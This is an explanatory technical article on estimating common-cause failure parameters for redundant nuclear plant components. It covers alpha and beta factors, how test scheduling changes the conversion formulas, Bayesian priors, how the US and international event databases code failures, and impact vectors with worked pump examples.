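# Estimating common-cause failure parameters from sparse operating-event data

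## Why redundant components fail together, and the numbers used to describe it

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more redundant components within a short time from one shared cause. Much of the literature on the subject concerns nuclear plants, because reactor safety systems depend on redundancy and have more pumps, valves or diesel generators than they need to do the job. If these components failed independently, a plant would almost never lose the whole set. But one badly written maintenance procedure or one design flaw can disable them all at once. Such events are so rare that a single plant may run for decades without one. Still, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) notes that most plant risk studies completed shortly before it had found common-cause failures to be significant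 contributors to the estimated frequency of core damage.

Those estimates come from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which many countries call probabilistic safety assessment. The analyst begins with an initiating event, such as the loss of outside electrical power, and draws an event tree that branches on whether each safety system works or fails. For each system, the analyst draws a fault tree, a diagram of logic gates that runs from the failure of the system down to "basic events" such as "pump A fails to start". Each basic event has a probability. The calculation multiplies probabilities where a gate needs several failures together and adds them, with a small correction for overlap, where any one failure is enough. Plant owners use the results in licensing and maintenance planning, and regulators use them to judge how serious an inspection finding is.

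### Two emergency pumps

Suppose a plant has two identical emergency pumps, A and B, that stand idle until needed. Either can deliver enough water alone, so the system fails only if both fail. Each pump fails to start once in every thousand demands. The total failure probability of one component, from all causes, is usually written Q_T, so here Q_T = 0.001. In a fault tree that treats the two pumps as independent, the probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

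That multiplication is valid only if the failure of A is no evidence about the state of B. If A and B are pumps of the same make, in the same building, under the same maintenance crew, the failure of one is some evidence about the other. The IAEA guide describes a pump that stops because moisture has got into its control cabinet. Someone had failed to seal the cabinet after maintenance, which did no harm until a steam leak made the room humid. The same thing would disable two pumps only if both cabinets were badly sealed and the steam reached both. A coupling factor is a property through which one cause can reach several components, such as a shared location, design or maintenance crew. A mechanic's lapse of attention seldom affects more than one pump unless the same person services several in quick succession, whereas an error in the written procedure affects every pump, whoever does the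 work.

Analysts look for coupling factors to decide which components to group together. A component group is a set of m similar redundant components that analysts think could fail from a shared cause. The two pumps form a group with m = 2. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term for components with a high potential for such failures, usually alike in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment.

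Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, reject giving a second pump either full credit for redundancy or none. Full credit hides real risks and leaves the operator too optimistic about the state of the plant. Giving no credit makes it impossible to see what a backup is worth, or where money spent on safety would do most good. A useful estimate gives partial credit, which requires a model with at least one extra parameter.

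### Dependence that the plant model already contains

Many failures that affect several components together fall outside the definition. Suppose pumps A and B draw power from the same electrical bus. If the bus loses power, both pumps stop, but the analyst doesn't need a special parameter for this. The bus has its own basic event, which feeds into the failure of each pump, so the fault tree already accounts for the joint failure. When a plant record shows a pump out of action because its bus had lost power, the IAEA's rules assign that event to the bus and don't count it as a pump failure. The same rules exclude cascades, in which the failure of one item causes the next to fail.

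The common-cause events in a plant model represent the remaining dependencies between components that could matter and whose mechanisms the model does not represent explicitly, so what they cover depends on how detailed the model is. Analysts studying the Surry plant in Virginia identified a way in which steam could disable all three trains of the auxiliary feedwater system, two with motor-driven pumps and one with a turbine-driven pump, and they added a term for it to the fault tree. Once a fault tree includes such a term, also counting that kind of event among the common-cause failures would count its risk twice.

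Digital controls raise a newer version of the boundary question. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two cases that engineers tend to conflate. In the first, redundant channels running software for the same function may all fail from one fault, which is a common-cause failure in the ordinary sense. In the second, one digital system may fail and disable several pumps and valves. Ma and colleagues want analysts to include the second case in the plant model as they would any other functional dependence.

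For standby components, the IAEA interprets "within a short time" in the definition as within the shortest interval between effective opportunities to reveal the failures, because idle equipment can be broken without anyone knowing. For running equipment, the window is the mission time, the period for which the risk assessment requires the component to keep running.

In the fault tree, the basic event "pump A fails to start" is replaced by an OR gate, whose output occurs if any one of its inputs occurs. With two pumps, the inputs are "A fails alone" and "A and B fail from one cause". With three pumps, pump A's gate has four inputs: A fails alone, A fails with B, A fails with C, and all three fail together. The event "A and B fail from one cause" is also an input to pump B's gate, so both pumps fail when it occurs.

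### Beta factors, Greek letters and alpha factors

Each of these new events needs a probability. Write Q_k for the probability that one particular set of k components, and no others in the group, fails from a shared cause; Q_1 is then the probability that one particular component fails alone. Analysts nearly always assume symmetry, so that in a group of three the pairs AB, AC and BC all have the same Q_2. A given pump in that group belongs to two pairs and one triple, and its total failure probability is

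Q_T = Q_1 + 2 Q_2 + Q_3.

For the pair of emergency pumps, the sum is Q_T = Q_1 + Q_2. The commonly used models divide Q_T among its parts in different ways.

The oldest and simplest model uses the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failure probability that comes from failures shared with the whole group. With a beta factor of 0.1, a tenth of pump A's failure probability comes from events that also disable pump B. If each pump has a failure probability of 0.001, the chance of losing both from one cause is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times the figure for independent failures. The IAEA guide offers 0.1 as a presumably conservative value for a first screening to identify which component groups deserve closer work. The model's drawback is that in larger groups, such as a set of four generators, it allows for the failure of one or all four, but not two or three.

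The multiple Greek letter model fills that gap with a chain of conditional probabilities. Beta becomes the probability that a component's failure is shared with at least one other component. Gamma is the probability that the failure is shared with at least two others, given that it is shared with at least one, and delta continues the series. The model covers every combination, but its parameters describe failures of individual components, while plant records list events that may each involve several components.

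Alpha factors start from the events. An alpha factor, α_k, is the fraction of failure events in a component group that involve exactly k components. If n_k is the number of recorded events in which k components failed, then

α_k = n_k / Σ n_j,

where the sum runs over all event sizes j from 1 to m. Ma and colleagues put it as a conditional probability: given that a failure event has happened in the group, α_k is the chance that it took out k components. The alpha factors of a group add up to one. According to Krcal and Bäckström (2014), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum*, the advantage over the Greek letters is that analysts can estimate alpha factors directly from failure data. American plant models use one or the other of these two systems almost everywhere.

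The IAEA guide cites two 1987 benchmark exercises, one European and one Scandinavian, which both found that the choice of model was unimportant as long as the analysts used a consistent set of data. Most of the difficulty lies in the data, starting with what α_k is a fraction of.

If a record of 100 failure events in pairs of pumps contains 97 in which one pump failed and 3 in which both did, then α_2 = 0.03. But the 3 joint events account for 6 of the 103 pump failures, or nearly 6%. A plant model needs this share rather than α_2, because Q_T is the failure probability of a pump. Converting α_2 to this share would be simple arithmetic if joint failures were as likely to be recorded as single failures.

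### Why the testing schedule changes the answer

Periodic tests reveal most faults in standby equipment, and plants organise them in two main ways. In non-staggered testing, the plant tests the whole group in one session, while in staggered testing it tests one component at a time, on dates spread over the cycle. If a component fails a staggered test, the crew tests all the others straight away and repairs whatever it finds broken; otherwise it does nothing more until the next test date.

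Joint failures have more chances to appear under staggered testing than under non-staggered testing. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, counts those chances for a group of three components, A, B and C. When a plant tests all three together, one session gives each possible event one chance to appear: three single failures, three pairs and one triple. Under staggered testing, a full cycle consists of three separate tests. The test of A can reveal A alone, AB, AC or ABC, and the tests of B and C follow the same pattern. Single failures still have three chances in all, but pairs now have six and the triple has three. In general, a joint failure of k components has k times as many chances to appear in a staggered record as in a non-staggered one.

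So the same alpha factor implies different probabilities, depending on the schedule that produced the events. For staggered testing the conversion is

Q_k = α_k Q_T / C(m−1, k−1),

and for non-staggered testing it is

Q_k = k α_k Q_T / [C(m−1, k−1) Σ j α_j].

Here C(m−1, k−1) is the number of sets of size k that include a given component, since its k−1 partners are chosen from the other m−1 components. Dividing by it splits the probability equally among those sets. The second formula also multiplies by k and divides by the sum of j α_j, which is the same conversion from events to components that turned 3/100 into 6/103. The first formula has no such terms because the staggered schedule has already counted each joint event k times.

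NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's guideline on common-cause modelling, gives both formulas but does not derive the one for staggered testing. Krcal and Bäckström supplied the missing steps. Under staggered testing, the expected number of events of size k is proportional to k C(m, k) Q_k, which equals m C(m−1, k−1) Q_k by a binomial identity. Since Q_T is the sum of C(m−1, k−1) Q_k over all k, these terms add up to m Q_T. Dividing each term by this total gives α_k = C(m−1, k−1) Q_k / Q_T, which rearranges to the formula.

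For the two emergency pumps, let α_2 = 0.0205, the mean of a prior based on events across the American industry. Then α_1 = 0.9795. The staggered formula gives Q_2 = 0.0205 × 0.001, about 2 in 100,000. The non-staggered formula gives 2 × 0.0205 × 0.001 / (0.9795 + 2 × 0.0205), about 4 in 100,000.

| Failures per million demands | Independence assumed | Staggered formula | Non-staggered formula |
|---|---|---|---|
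| Both pumps fail from one cause | 0 | 20.5 | 40.2 |
| Both pumps fail by coincidence | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Both pumps fail, total | 1.0 | 21.5 | 41.1 |

Under either formula, shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of the total, although only one failure event in fifty is a joint failure. Making each pump less prone to independent faults would therefore hardly change the result. The two right-hand columns differ by a factor of two, which is less than either differs from the result under independence, and this difference comes entirely from an assumption about test dates.

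The same numbers apply when a plant finds one pump already broken. Bäckström and colleagues, who write software for plant risk models, describe three ways to treat the fault. The analyst can treat it as affecting only pump A, which leaves B's failure probability at about one in a thousand. Alternatively, the analyst can assume that every common-cause event involving A has happened, so that B counts as failed too. An intermediate, conditional treatment applies when a shared cause is possible but unconfirmed. The probability that the same cause has disabled B is then Q_2 / Q_T, which is 2% or 4% for these pumps. If B passes a test, the analyst can go back to the first treatment.

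Krcal and Bäckström examine how staggered testing affects the time that failures stay hidden. A standby pump may break the day after a test and stay broken, unnoticed, until the next. If two pumps, A and B, are tested in turn, a successful test of A also shows that no joint failure of A and B is present. Joint failures are therefore tested for twice as often as a fault in one pump alone, and stay hidden for half as long on average. Staggered testing can lower the average probability of an event involving k components by up to a factor of k.

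Krcal and Bäckström leave open whether staggered testing should lower Q_T. If a test of B can clear a hidden joint failure, it also lowers the failure probability of A, and Q_T should fall. The staggered formula keeps Q_T fixed and in effect moves the missing probability onto events involving fewer components. Krcal and Bäckström calculated the difference for five published sets of alpha factors, each for four components. Full credit for testing would lower Q_T by between 3.3% and 6.5% in four of the sets, and by 21.7% in the fifth, where joint events were unusually common. They also warn against taking the credit twice by applying the staggered formula in a calculation that already tracks test dates over time.

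Analysts often don't know which test schedule produced their data. Degonish, an engineer at the power company Vistra, points out that the coding of industry events generally does not include it. Diesel generators are an exception, because plant licences require staggered tests, and when one generator is out of order the operator must check the other within 24 hours. The industry data for generators that failed to start contain about 145 single failures and one event in which both members of a pair failed. Treated as staggered data, these counts give a probability of 1/146.4, or 0.7%, that a failed generator's twin has failed with it. The non-staggered formula would give 1.4% from the same counts. An analyst who has to use that formula can still get 0.7% by dividing each n_k by k before computing the alpha factors.

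### From counts to distributions

The fraction n_k / Σ n_j is the maximum likelihood estimate of α_k, the value that makes the recorded events most probable. It is hard to improve on when data are plentiful. If the record contains only one joint failure, however, a second would roughly double the estimate. If the record contains none, the estimate is zero, and the analyst would be back to multiplying independent failure probabilities on the basis of a short record.

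Bayesian estimation avoids this by starting from a prior, a probability distribution for how plausible each value of the parameter is before the analyst looks at a particular set of data. The analyst then uses the data to update the prior, and the resulting distribution is called the posterior. For a fraction between zero and one, the convenient prior is the beta distribution, which is unrelated to the beta factor despite its name. It has two parameters, a and b, and its average is a / (a + b).

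The parameters a and b are easiest to read as pseudo-counts. A prior with these parameters has the same weight as a record in which a events were joint and b were single. To update it, the analyst adds the number of real joint events to a and the number of real single events to b, which gives another beta distribution. Groups of more than two components have more than two event sizes, so the analyst uses a Dirichlet distribution instead. It describes a set of fractions that add up to one, has one pseudo-count for each event size, and is updated in the same way.

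The figure of 0.0205 is the mean of a prior with a = 0.469 and b = 22.4. This prior has a wide spread because it weighs only as much as a record of about 23 failure events, of which less than half of one was joint. Its median is near 0.009 and its 95th percentile near 0.08. For the two pumps, that range would put the staggered Q_2 between about 1 in 100,000 and 8 in 100,000, though it could also be lower. The mean is well above the median because a few large values pull it up.

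The diesel generator data include one joint failure, which raises a to 1.469, and 145.4 single failures, which raise b to 167.8. The posterior average is therefore 1.469 / 169.3, or 0.0087. This falls between the prior average of 0.0205 and the 0.0068 estimated from the data alone, but is much closer to the latter because 146 real events outweigh 23 notional ones. If the record had contained no joint failure, the posterior average would have been 0.469 / 168.3, or about 0.003, rather than zero.

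The testing schedule matters here too. Degonish notes that the events behind the prior come from a mixture of component types and test schemes, so dividing by k corrects the new counts but not the pseudo-counts. After the update, the two formulas no longer agree: the staggered formula gives a 0.9% chance that the twin generator has also failed, and the non-staggered formula with corrected counts gives 1.1%. An error in Degonish's closing table hides a larger difference. For generators that fail to start, with Q_T = 0.00222, the table gives joint probabilities of 1.93 in 100,000 under the staggered formula and 1.91 in 100,000 under the non-staggered formula with uncorrected counts. The second figure omits the factor k, and the formula printed earlier in the paper gives 3.82 in 100,000.

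### Pooled ratios and local failure rates

Both conversion formulas use a set of alpha factors and a value of Q_T, which can come from different sources. Analysts usually take the alpha factors from events at many plants, and Q_T from the records of the plant being studied if those records are sufficient.

Part of the reason is that joint failures are rare. If the plant in the example tests its two pumps every month, one of them will fail about once in forty years, and with a few dozen similar pumps on site, the plant can collect enough failures to estimate Q_T from its own data. At a joint failure probability of 2 in 100,000, it would need about four thousand years of monthly tests to expect one joint failure. Pooling data across plants shortens the wait, but Ma and colleagues counted only 13 common-cause events of any type in the whole American industry from 2017 to 2020.

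Ratios are also easier to pool than rates. To estimate Q_2 directly, the analyst would divide the number of joint failures by the number of times a pair of components had faced a demand, and would have to reconstruct that second number from the operating practices of every plant in the pool. The demands cancel out in α_2 because joint and single failures came from the same tests, so the calculation needs only a list of failure events. The IAEA guide describes a plant with good data on single failures and too little on joint ones as the most common situation, and prefers the alpha factor model partly for this reason. Assumptions about demands are still built into the formulas, however, which is why the formulas have to account for the test schedule.

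The IAEA guide says in the same passage that common-cause failures are generally considered specific to the plant, which complicates pooling. It addresses this by having analysts reread each event from elsewhere and ask what it would have meant at their own plant. The formulas also assume that joint failure probabilities are proportional to Q_T. If a plant halves Q_T by buying better bearings, its computed joint failure probability halves too, even if the most likely shared cause is an error in a maintenance procedure, which new bearings would not correct.

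Some arguments that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe also multiply probabilities, one for each premise that has to be true, and the product is only as reliable as the treatment of dependence between the premises. The pump analyst can use a few dozen recorded events from other plants, but nobody has a failure record for the premises of an AI risk argument. The second question is therefore which of the analyst's methods would still be useful for such arguments.

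## Finding and coding common-cause events

The event data used to estimate U.S. alpha factors come from a database that Idaho National Laboratory (INL) maintains for the NRC, with entries going back to 1980. Engineers read reports of equipment failures at commercial reactors, decide which ones describe common-cause failures, and code what happened and why. They also count the failures that affected only one component.

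### Where the reports come from

*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) lists three sources of event data. The first is licensee event reports, which plant owners must send to the NRC after certain kinds of events. The other two are industry files of component failures. The Nuclear Plant Reliability Data System covers the years before 1997, and the Industry Reporting and Information System (IRIS) covers later years. IRIS, which has had two earlier names, is run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body. Plant owners often don't have to file a licensee event report when one pump fails a routine test while its twin still works, so the industry files matter most for single failures.

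Slides hosted by PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator, describe how the nuclear data are collected and checked. Every utility must supply the figures for a performance index that the NRC uses in its oversight, and some supply much more. One qualified engineer codes each record, and a second checks it independently. Twice a year, software picks a random sample of records for a further quality review.

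According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Reliability and Availability Data System (RADS)*, the IRIS data are proprietary, so the NRC gives the database only to its own staff and to plant owners who belong to INPO. The NRC can publish industry averages, but not the failures of a particular plant. An outside reader can therefore learn that motor-driven pumps failed to start in four common-cause events from 2006 to 2020, but can't read the full records to judge whether all four belong in the count.

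### What counts as a common-cause event

Ma and Kvarfordt give four criteria, all of which an event must meet:

1. At least two components of one system fail, or become degraded, at the same plant.
2. The failures happen close enough together to put in doubt the job that the risk assessment requires of the components.
3. The failures have a single shared cause, and a coupling factor makes other components in the group susceptible to the same cause and the same kind of failure.
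4. The failures do not result from a failure of equipment outside the component's boundary.

Under the first criterion, two pumps that still ran, but badly, can count as a common-cause event. INL calls an event complete only if every component in the group failed fully and neither the timing nor the shared cause is in doubt. All other events are partial, and most enter the calculation with fractional weights.

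The words "at the same plant" also limit which events are counted. INL collects events one reactor at a time, although neighbouring reactors may have diesel generators of the same design under the same maintenance crew. Ma and colleagues note that some plant models use single-reactor alpha factors for joint failures across reactors, and that these factors are probably too high because coupling between reactors is usually weaker. INL plans a limited search by site, covering diesel generators and some of the pumps and screens that supply cooling water.

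The fourth criterion excludes cases like the two pumps that stopped because their shared electrical bus lost power. Since the 2015 update, INL has also left out of its estimates any event that plant models already represent explicitly, and equipment that was out of service for maintenance but had not failed. Some boundary cases remain in the data. For example, the cause code "state of another component" covers a diesel generator that fails because its storage tank is empty. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) argue in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* that INL should either include the tank within the generator's boundary or record the failure against the tank. Wishart and Kiper work for the research institute EPRI and the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, which both serve the industry whose failures the database records.

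### Coding the pump in the humid room

The NRC's coding manual, NUREG/CR-6268, uses the same example as the IAEA guide, the pump that failed after someone left its control cabinet unsealed. The proximate cause is the condition that an investigator can readily identify as leading to the failure, here high humidity. The unsealed cabinet is a conditioning event, which made the pump more susceptible to failure without stopping it. The steam leak is the trigger event, which set off the failure. Wishart and colleagues add that the leak itself could have come from a flaw in the pipe, from wear, or from a flange that a mechanic had not tightened enough.

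The coder can enter only one cause. The 16 codes fall into five groups: component (including wear), design (including errors in manufacture and installation), environment, human, and other (including unknown causes). Coders usually enter the proximate cause, because plant reports often do not give the root cause. Sometimes nobody found it, and sometimes the report was due before the investigation ended. Entering humidity as the cause puts this pump event in the environment group. A coder who thought the unsealed cabinet was more important would choose "inadequate maintenance", or "inadequate procedure" if the written instructions never mentioned sealing. Both of those codes are in the human group.

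The coupling factor is a separate entry, with 11 codes. Suppose two pumps failed this way. Steam reached both because they were in the same room, which is an environmental coupling. Both cabinets were open because the same crew had serviced them, which is a maintenance coupling. The difference matters for prevention because a wall between the pumps could keep steam from reaching both, but it wouldn't stop the crew from leaving cabinets open.

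Ma and Kvarfordt found that design was the most common cause group among all events from 1997 to 2020, followed by human causes. Among complete failures, environment, human and design causes were almost equally common, with environment slightly ahead. Design was also the most common coupling factor among all events, but environment was the most common among complete failures since 2006. Because most recorded events are partial, a plant that set its priorities by the overall ranking could neglect the causes most likely to disable every component in a group.

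### Why single failures matter as much

An alpha factor is a fraction of all failure events, so the number of single failures affects it as much as the number of joint ones. INL calls the single failures "independent" and sorts them by system, component type and failure mode to match the joint events. For motor-driven pumps that failed to start, it counted 4 joint events and about 340 independent failures. Missing half of the independent failures would have roughly doubled the raw α_2, as would finding four more joint events.

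A correction in the 2022 revision had an even larger effect. Most pressurised-water reactors have only one turbine-driven pump in the auxiliary feedwater system, and just five American reactors have two or more. INL's original estimate included single failures from the one-pump reactors too, giving about 60 failures to start and no joint failures. A reactor's only turbine-driven pump cannot fail jointly with another, so its failures are no evidence of how often such pumps fail together. When INL restricted the count to the five reactors, no failures were left, single or joint. The estimate of α_2 rose from 0.0057 back to the prior's 0.0205, more than tripling even though neither count included a joint failure.

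Another correction removed a standby system from the data for pumps that normally run. Joint failures to start fell from 2 to 0, but independent failures also fell, from 191 to 84. The estimate of α_2 for pairs dropped by about a third, while α_3 for groups of three rose by about 9%, even though no joint failures remained in the data.

Uneven reporting by utilities could distort the denominator in the same way. If a database contains every joint failure but only half of the single ones, its α_2 will be nearly twice what it should be. If the analyst also takes Q_T from that database, Q_T will be too low by a similar factor and the two errors will largely cancel. But Q_T usually comes from a plant's own complete logs, and then the errors won't cancel. In *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026) advise particular caution with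 alpha factors when the total failure rate comes from another source.

### A shrinking record

Ma and colleagues report how many common-cause events INL recorded from 1997 to 2020:

| Period | All events | Per year | Complete failures | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 | 1.0 |
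| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.5 |

Both rates fell by about 90%. At least part of the improvement is probably real, because complete failures made up 15% of events in both the first and last periods. If coders had only become less willing to record doubtful cases, partial events should have declined much faster than complete failures, which are hard to overlook. Fewer joint events do not necessarily lower the alpha factor, because single failures may have become rarer too, but the average α_2 for pairs did fall, from 0.041 in the prior based on 1991–2005 to 0.0205 in the one based on 1997–2015.

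The table adds up to 405 events. Wishart and colleagues cite 434 for the same years, from a 2021 feasibility study by Idaho National Laboratory, and neither paper explains the difference of 29. The table may leave out 2006. Wishart and colleagues count 164 events for 2006–2020, and the table has 135 for 2007–2020, which would leave 29 for 2006. The match may be a coincidence. If the table does omit 2006, the average for 2002–2006 should be 27 a year, and the decline would look much the same.

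The decline in common-cause events makes the parameters harder to estimate. Analysts want recent data because old events may reflect faults that plants have since corrected. INL has therefore moved the start of its estimation period from 1980 to 1985, then to 1991, 1997 and 2006, and now uses a moving 15-year window. In the 2020 update, INL dropped many combinations of system, component and failure mode that had no joint events and at most one failure of a single component, because the estimates would have been almost identical to the prior. For nine years of the next window, 2011–2025, the table shows only 57 events of all kinds. Ma and colleagues warn that INL may need a new method to get meaningful estimates from so few events.

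### Disputes over the coding

Wishart and colleagues object that one cause code per event is too few. In their example, a part wears out and an inspection should have caught the wear. The coder has to choose either the component or the maintenance programme as the cause, but Wishart and colleagues would give each a weight of 0.5. The coding manual acknowledges that a single cause is often too simple. The separate coupling code records some of what the cause code leaves out, as it would for the two pumps in the humid room. INL has recommended a revised classification that would relate causes more closely to coupling factors, though each event would still have only one cause.

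Linked records can also have different cause codes. Each common-cause event has its own record, and so does each component failure within it. Wishart and colleagues list five events in which the codes differ, but they do not report how often this happens overall. In two events, the differing codes, such as "age or wear" and another internal fault, belong to the same cause group, while in the other three they belong to different groups. In one of these three, the event record lists the cause as an error in construction or installation, which belongs to the design group, but both component records list an inadequate procedure, which belongs to the human group.

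These two objections have little effect on ordinary alpha factors, because the cause code does not change the count of joint and single failures. They do affect causal alpha factors, which use only failures with one kind of cause. Another imbalance also affects causal alpha factors, since the code for unknown causes covers 2 joint events and about 438 independent failures. Wishart and colleagues think it more likely that joint events come with fuller descriptions, or that coders try harder to explain them, than that failures from unknown causes almost never spread.

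The dispute over "setpoint" failures is about what counts as a failure. A safety valve should open at a set pressure, but a test may find that it opens slightly outside the permitted range. Wishart and colleagues found that this failure mode, "setpoint out of tolerance", accounts for 53 of the 164 common-cause events from 2006 to 2020, or 32%. The similarly named cause code, "setpoint drift", has no common-cause events. Wishart and colleagues argue that such a valve is outside a licence limit but still works, and that these events probably don't belong in a failure database. Ma and Kvarfordt reply that INL leaves this failure mode out when it estimates parameters. Wishart and colleagues agree that the direct effect is limited, though they found the events still present in one all-inclusive data set. The events also remain in the published totals, which probably explains why the main steam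 system, with its many safety valves, has the most common-cause events overall but ranks well below the circulating water system for complete failures.

Wishart and colleagues would also remove events caused by extreme environmental stress, such as debris clogging the cooling water intake. From 2006 to 2020 there were 21 of these events and about 64 independent failures, which gives an α_2 of 0.219, ten times the industry prior. Ordinary common-cause models treat such failures as equally likely after any initiating event, although the debris that blocks the strainers may also be what caused the reactor to shut down. Wishart and colleagues want plant models to represent these failures as consequences of that initiating event. INL already calculates separate values for strainers and screens that clog under extreme conditions, but doing so does not link the clogging to the initiating event.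 If INL accepted both proposals, and no event belonged to both groups, 90 of the 164 events would remain.

### Pooling across countries

The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) began in 1994 because most countries had too few events of their own. Its nine current members, including the United States, operate 202 reactors, about 48% of the world's total. A country can see the data for a component type only if it submits its own complete record for the same type and period. Access doesn't depend on how many reactors the country has. The ICDE Project keeps the raw data confidential, as INPO does, and publishes only its analyses.

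Chatri and colleagues count 2,197 events, of which 173 were complete failures, 267 were partial failures, and the rest were lesser impairments. ICDE calls a failure partial when at least two components in the group, but not all, failed fully. The record covers about 209,000 group-years, where one group-year is one component group observed for a year. On average, a group would have an event about once a century and a complete failure about once in 1,200 years. Rates differ widely between equipment types. Diesel generators had an event about once in 18 group-years, and heat exchangers about once in 290.

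Counts from different editions of the ICDE database are hard to compare. Brück, Johanson and colleagues report in *Recent Insights from the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* that ICDE had twelve member countries and 1,810 events in November 2017. The total for centrifugal pumps has since risen from 399 to 460, but the number of complete pump failures has fallen from 51 to 48. Because these counts are cumulative, some events must have been recoded or withdrawn. This may be partly because Korea, the Netherlands and Spain are no longer members.

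Pooling has helped most with questions about causes. Chatri and colleagues credit it with the finding that complete failures most often result from human actions in design or operation, and less often from manufacturing defects. ICDE analysts have also identified 87 events that affected more than one reactor, which the American search by individual reactor is poorly suited to find. They have begun to collect joint failures of different types of component (nine so far) and failures of digital control equipment (ten events in only 59 group-years).

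For a study of safety culture, ICDE analysts had to infer attitudes and management failings from short event descriptions, so they recorded how sure they were of each inference. They gave a weight of 1 to a deficiency that the description stated outright or that they could not reasonably doubt, 0.5 to one that was very likely, and 0.1 to one with only some support. Human actions or inadequate procedures caused about 77% of the 142 events in the study, so Chatri and colleagues suggest assigning different staff to redundant components.

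Using the pooled data to calculate probabilities is harder, because an event with minor impairments may be reportable in one country but not in another. Plants also differ in design, maintenance and regulation, and their component boundaries may not match those in the analyst's model. In trial calculations for diesel generators and centrifugal pumps, ICDE analysts had to discard events and component groups that did not apply, and some of the data sets were still significantly mixed. Even so, their point estimates were close to those in German and Nordic data books.

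## Impact vectors: counting events whose meaning is uncertain

Suppose one of two standby pumps fails to start when tested. Three weeks later the other starts on test, but a bearing runs hot, and the engineers doubt that the pump would have lasted through an emergency. Both pumps turn out to be short of grease. The same mechanic probably serviced them, but the maintenance log is unclear. The two pumps may have suffered a common-cause failure, or one may have failed while the other had a minor, unrelated fault.

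To estimate an alpha factor, an analyst has to decide how to count this event. Counting only the clear joint failures would make α_2 too low, and counting every suspicious pair would make it too high, so analysts divide the event between the categories. An impact vector lists the fractional counts that one recorded event contributes to failures of one, two, three or more components. Each is an expected count. To calculate it, the analyst lists the hypotheses about what happened, gives each a probability, multiplies the count under each hypothesis by that probability, and adds the results.

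INL illustrates this with a group of three pumps. Two failed, and the analyst assigns a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that the third failed too. The event is then a double failure, counted as (0, 1, 0), with probability 0.9, or a triple failure, counted as (0, 0, 1), with probability 0.1. The probability-weighted average is (0, 0.9, 0.1). The first number is zero because at least two pumps failed in either case.

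*Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1989) introduced the impact vector to American guidance, and later NRC studies made it standard practice.

### The three weights

Coders for the American database enter three kinds of weight for each event instead of writing out a list of hypotheses, and software computes the vector.

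The coder assigns each component in the group a component degradation value, which is the coder's probability that the component would have failed if the plant had needed it. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's coding manual for American events, *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System*, mainly uses 1 for a component that has failed completely, 0.5 for a degraded component that can still do part of its job, 0.1 for a slight or incipient fault, and 0 for a component that works.

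The timing factor measures how close the failures came to being simultaneous, and the shared cause factor measures how confident the coder is that one cause links them. Both use the levels 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Timing needs a probability because the coder usually knows when the crew found the faults, but not whether both pumps would have been out of action at the same moment in an emergency.

The software multiplies the timing factor by the shared cause factor to get x, the probability that the faults were one event. The probability that they were separate events in two similar components is 1 − x.

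The greased pumps might get degradation values of 1 and 0.5, a timing factor of 0.5 and a shared cause factor of 0.5, which makes x = 0.25. The possibilities are then as follows.

| What may be true | Probability | Single failures | Joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second pump would have failed, as part of one event | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
| The second pump would have failed, as a separate event | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 2 | 0 |
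| The second pump would have worked | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected count | | 1.25 | 0.125 |

The impact vector is (1.25, 0.125). For any two components with degradation values p and q, the same reasoning gives

joint count = x p q

single count = p + q − 2 x p q.

The second formula follows from the first. On average, p + q components have failed. Each joint failure accounts for two of them, and the rest are single failures. The counts can add up to more than one because two separate failures count as two events.

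The single count plus twice the joint count therefore always equals p + q, whatever the value of x. The timing and shared cause factors don't change the total number of component failures recorded, only how many of them the analyst treats as having happened together.

Larger groups need one more step. The software first supposes that all the faults belong to one event and works out F_k, the probability that exactly k components would have failed. In a group of three with degradation values p, q and r, for instance,

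F_2 = p q (1 − r) + p r (1 − q) + q r (1 − p).

For k of two or more, the count for k components is then x F_k. The count for one component is x F_1 plus (1 − x) times the sum of the degradation values. With degradation values of 1, 1 and 0.1 and no doubt about timing or cause, these formulas reproduce INL's (0, 0.9, 0.1).

### Two entries from the database

*Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) gives the impact vectors of twelve events as examples. It doesn't give the weights, but for a group of two they can be calculated from the impact vector.

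Event 219-1998-0207 has the vector (1.8, 0.1). The single count plus twice the joint count is 2, so p + q = 2. Neither value can exceed 1, so both components must have failed completely. The joint count then equals x, so x is 0.1. On the manual's scales, one of the two factors must therefore have been 0.1 and the other 1. The coder was certain that both components had failed, but seriously doubted either that the failures were close enough in time or that they had the same cause.

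Event 237-1998-0219 has the vector (1.45, 0.025), so p + q = 1.5. The only values on the scale that sum to 1.5 are 1 and 0.5, so one component had failed and the other was degraded. Dividing 0.025 by the product of these values, 0.5, gives x = 0.05, which is 0.5 times 0.1. We cannot tell from the vector which of these two numbers is the timing factor.

These weights are inferences from the published vectors, and INL has not released them. The fit to both events is some evidence that they are right, because with three levels for each factor, x can take only six values (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01), and each event's x exactly equals one of them.

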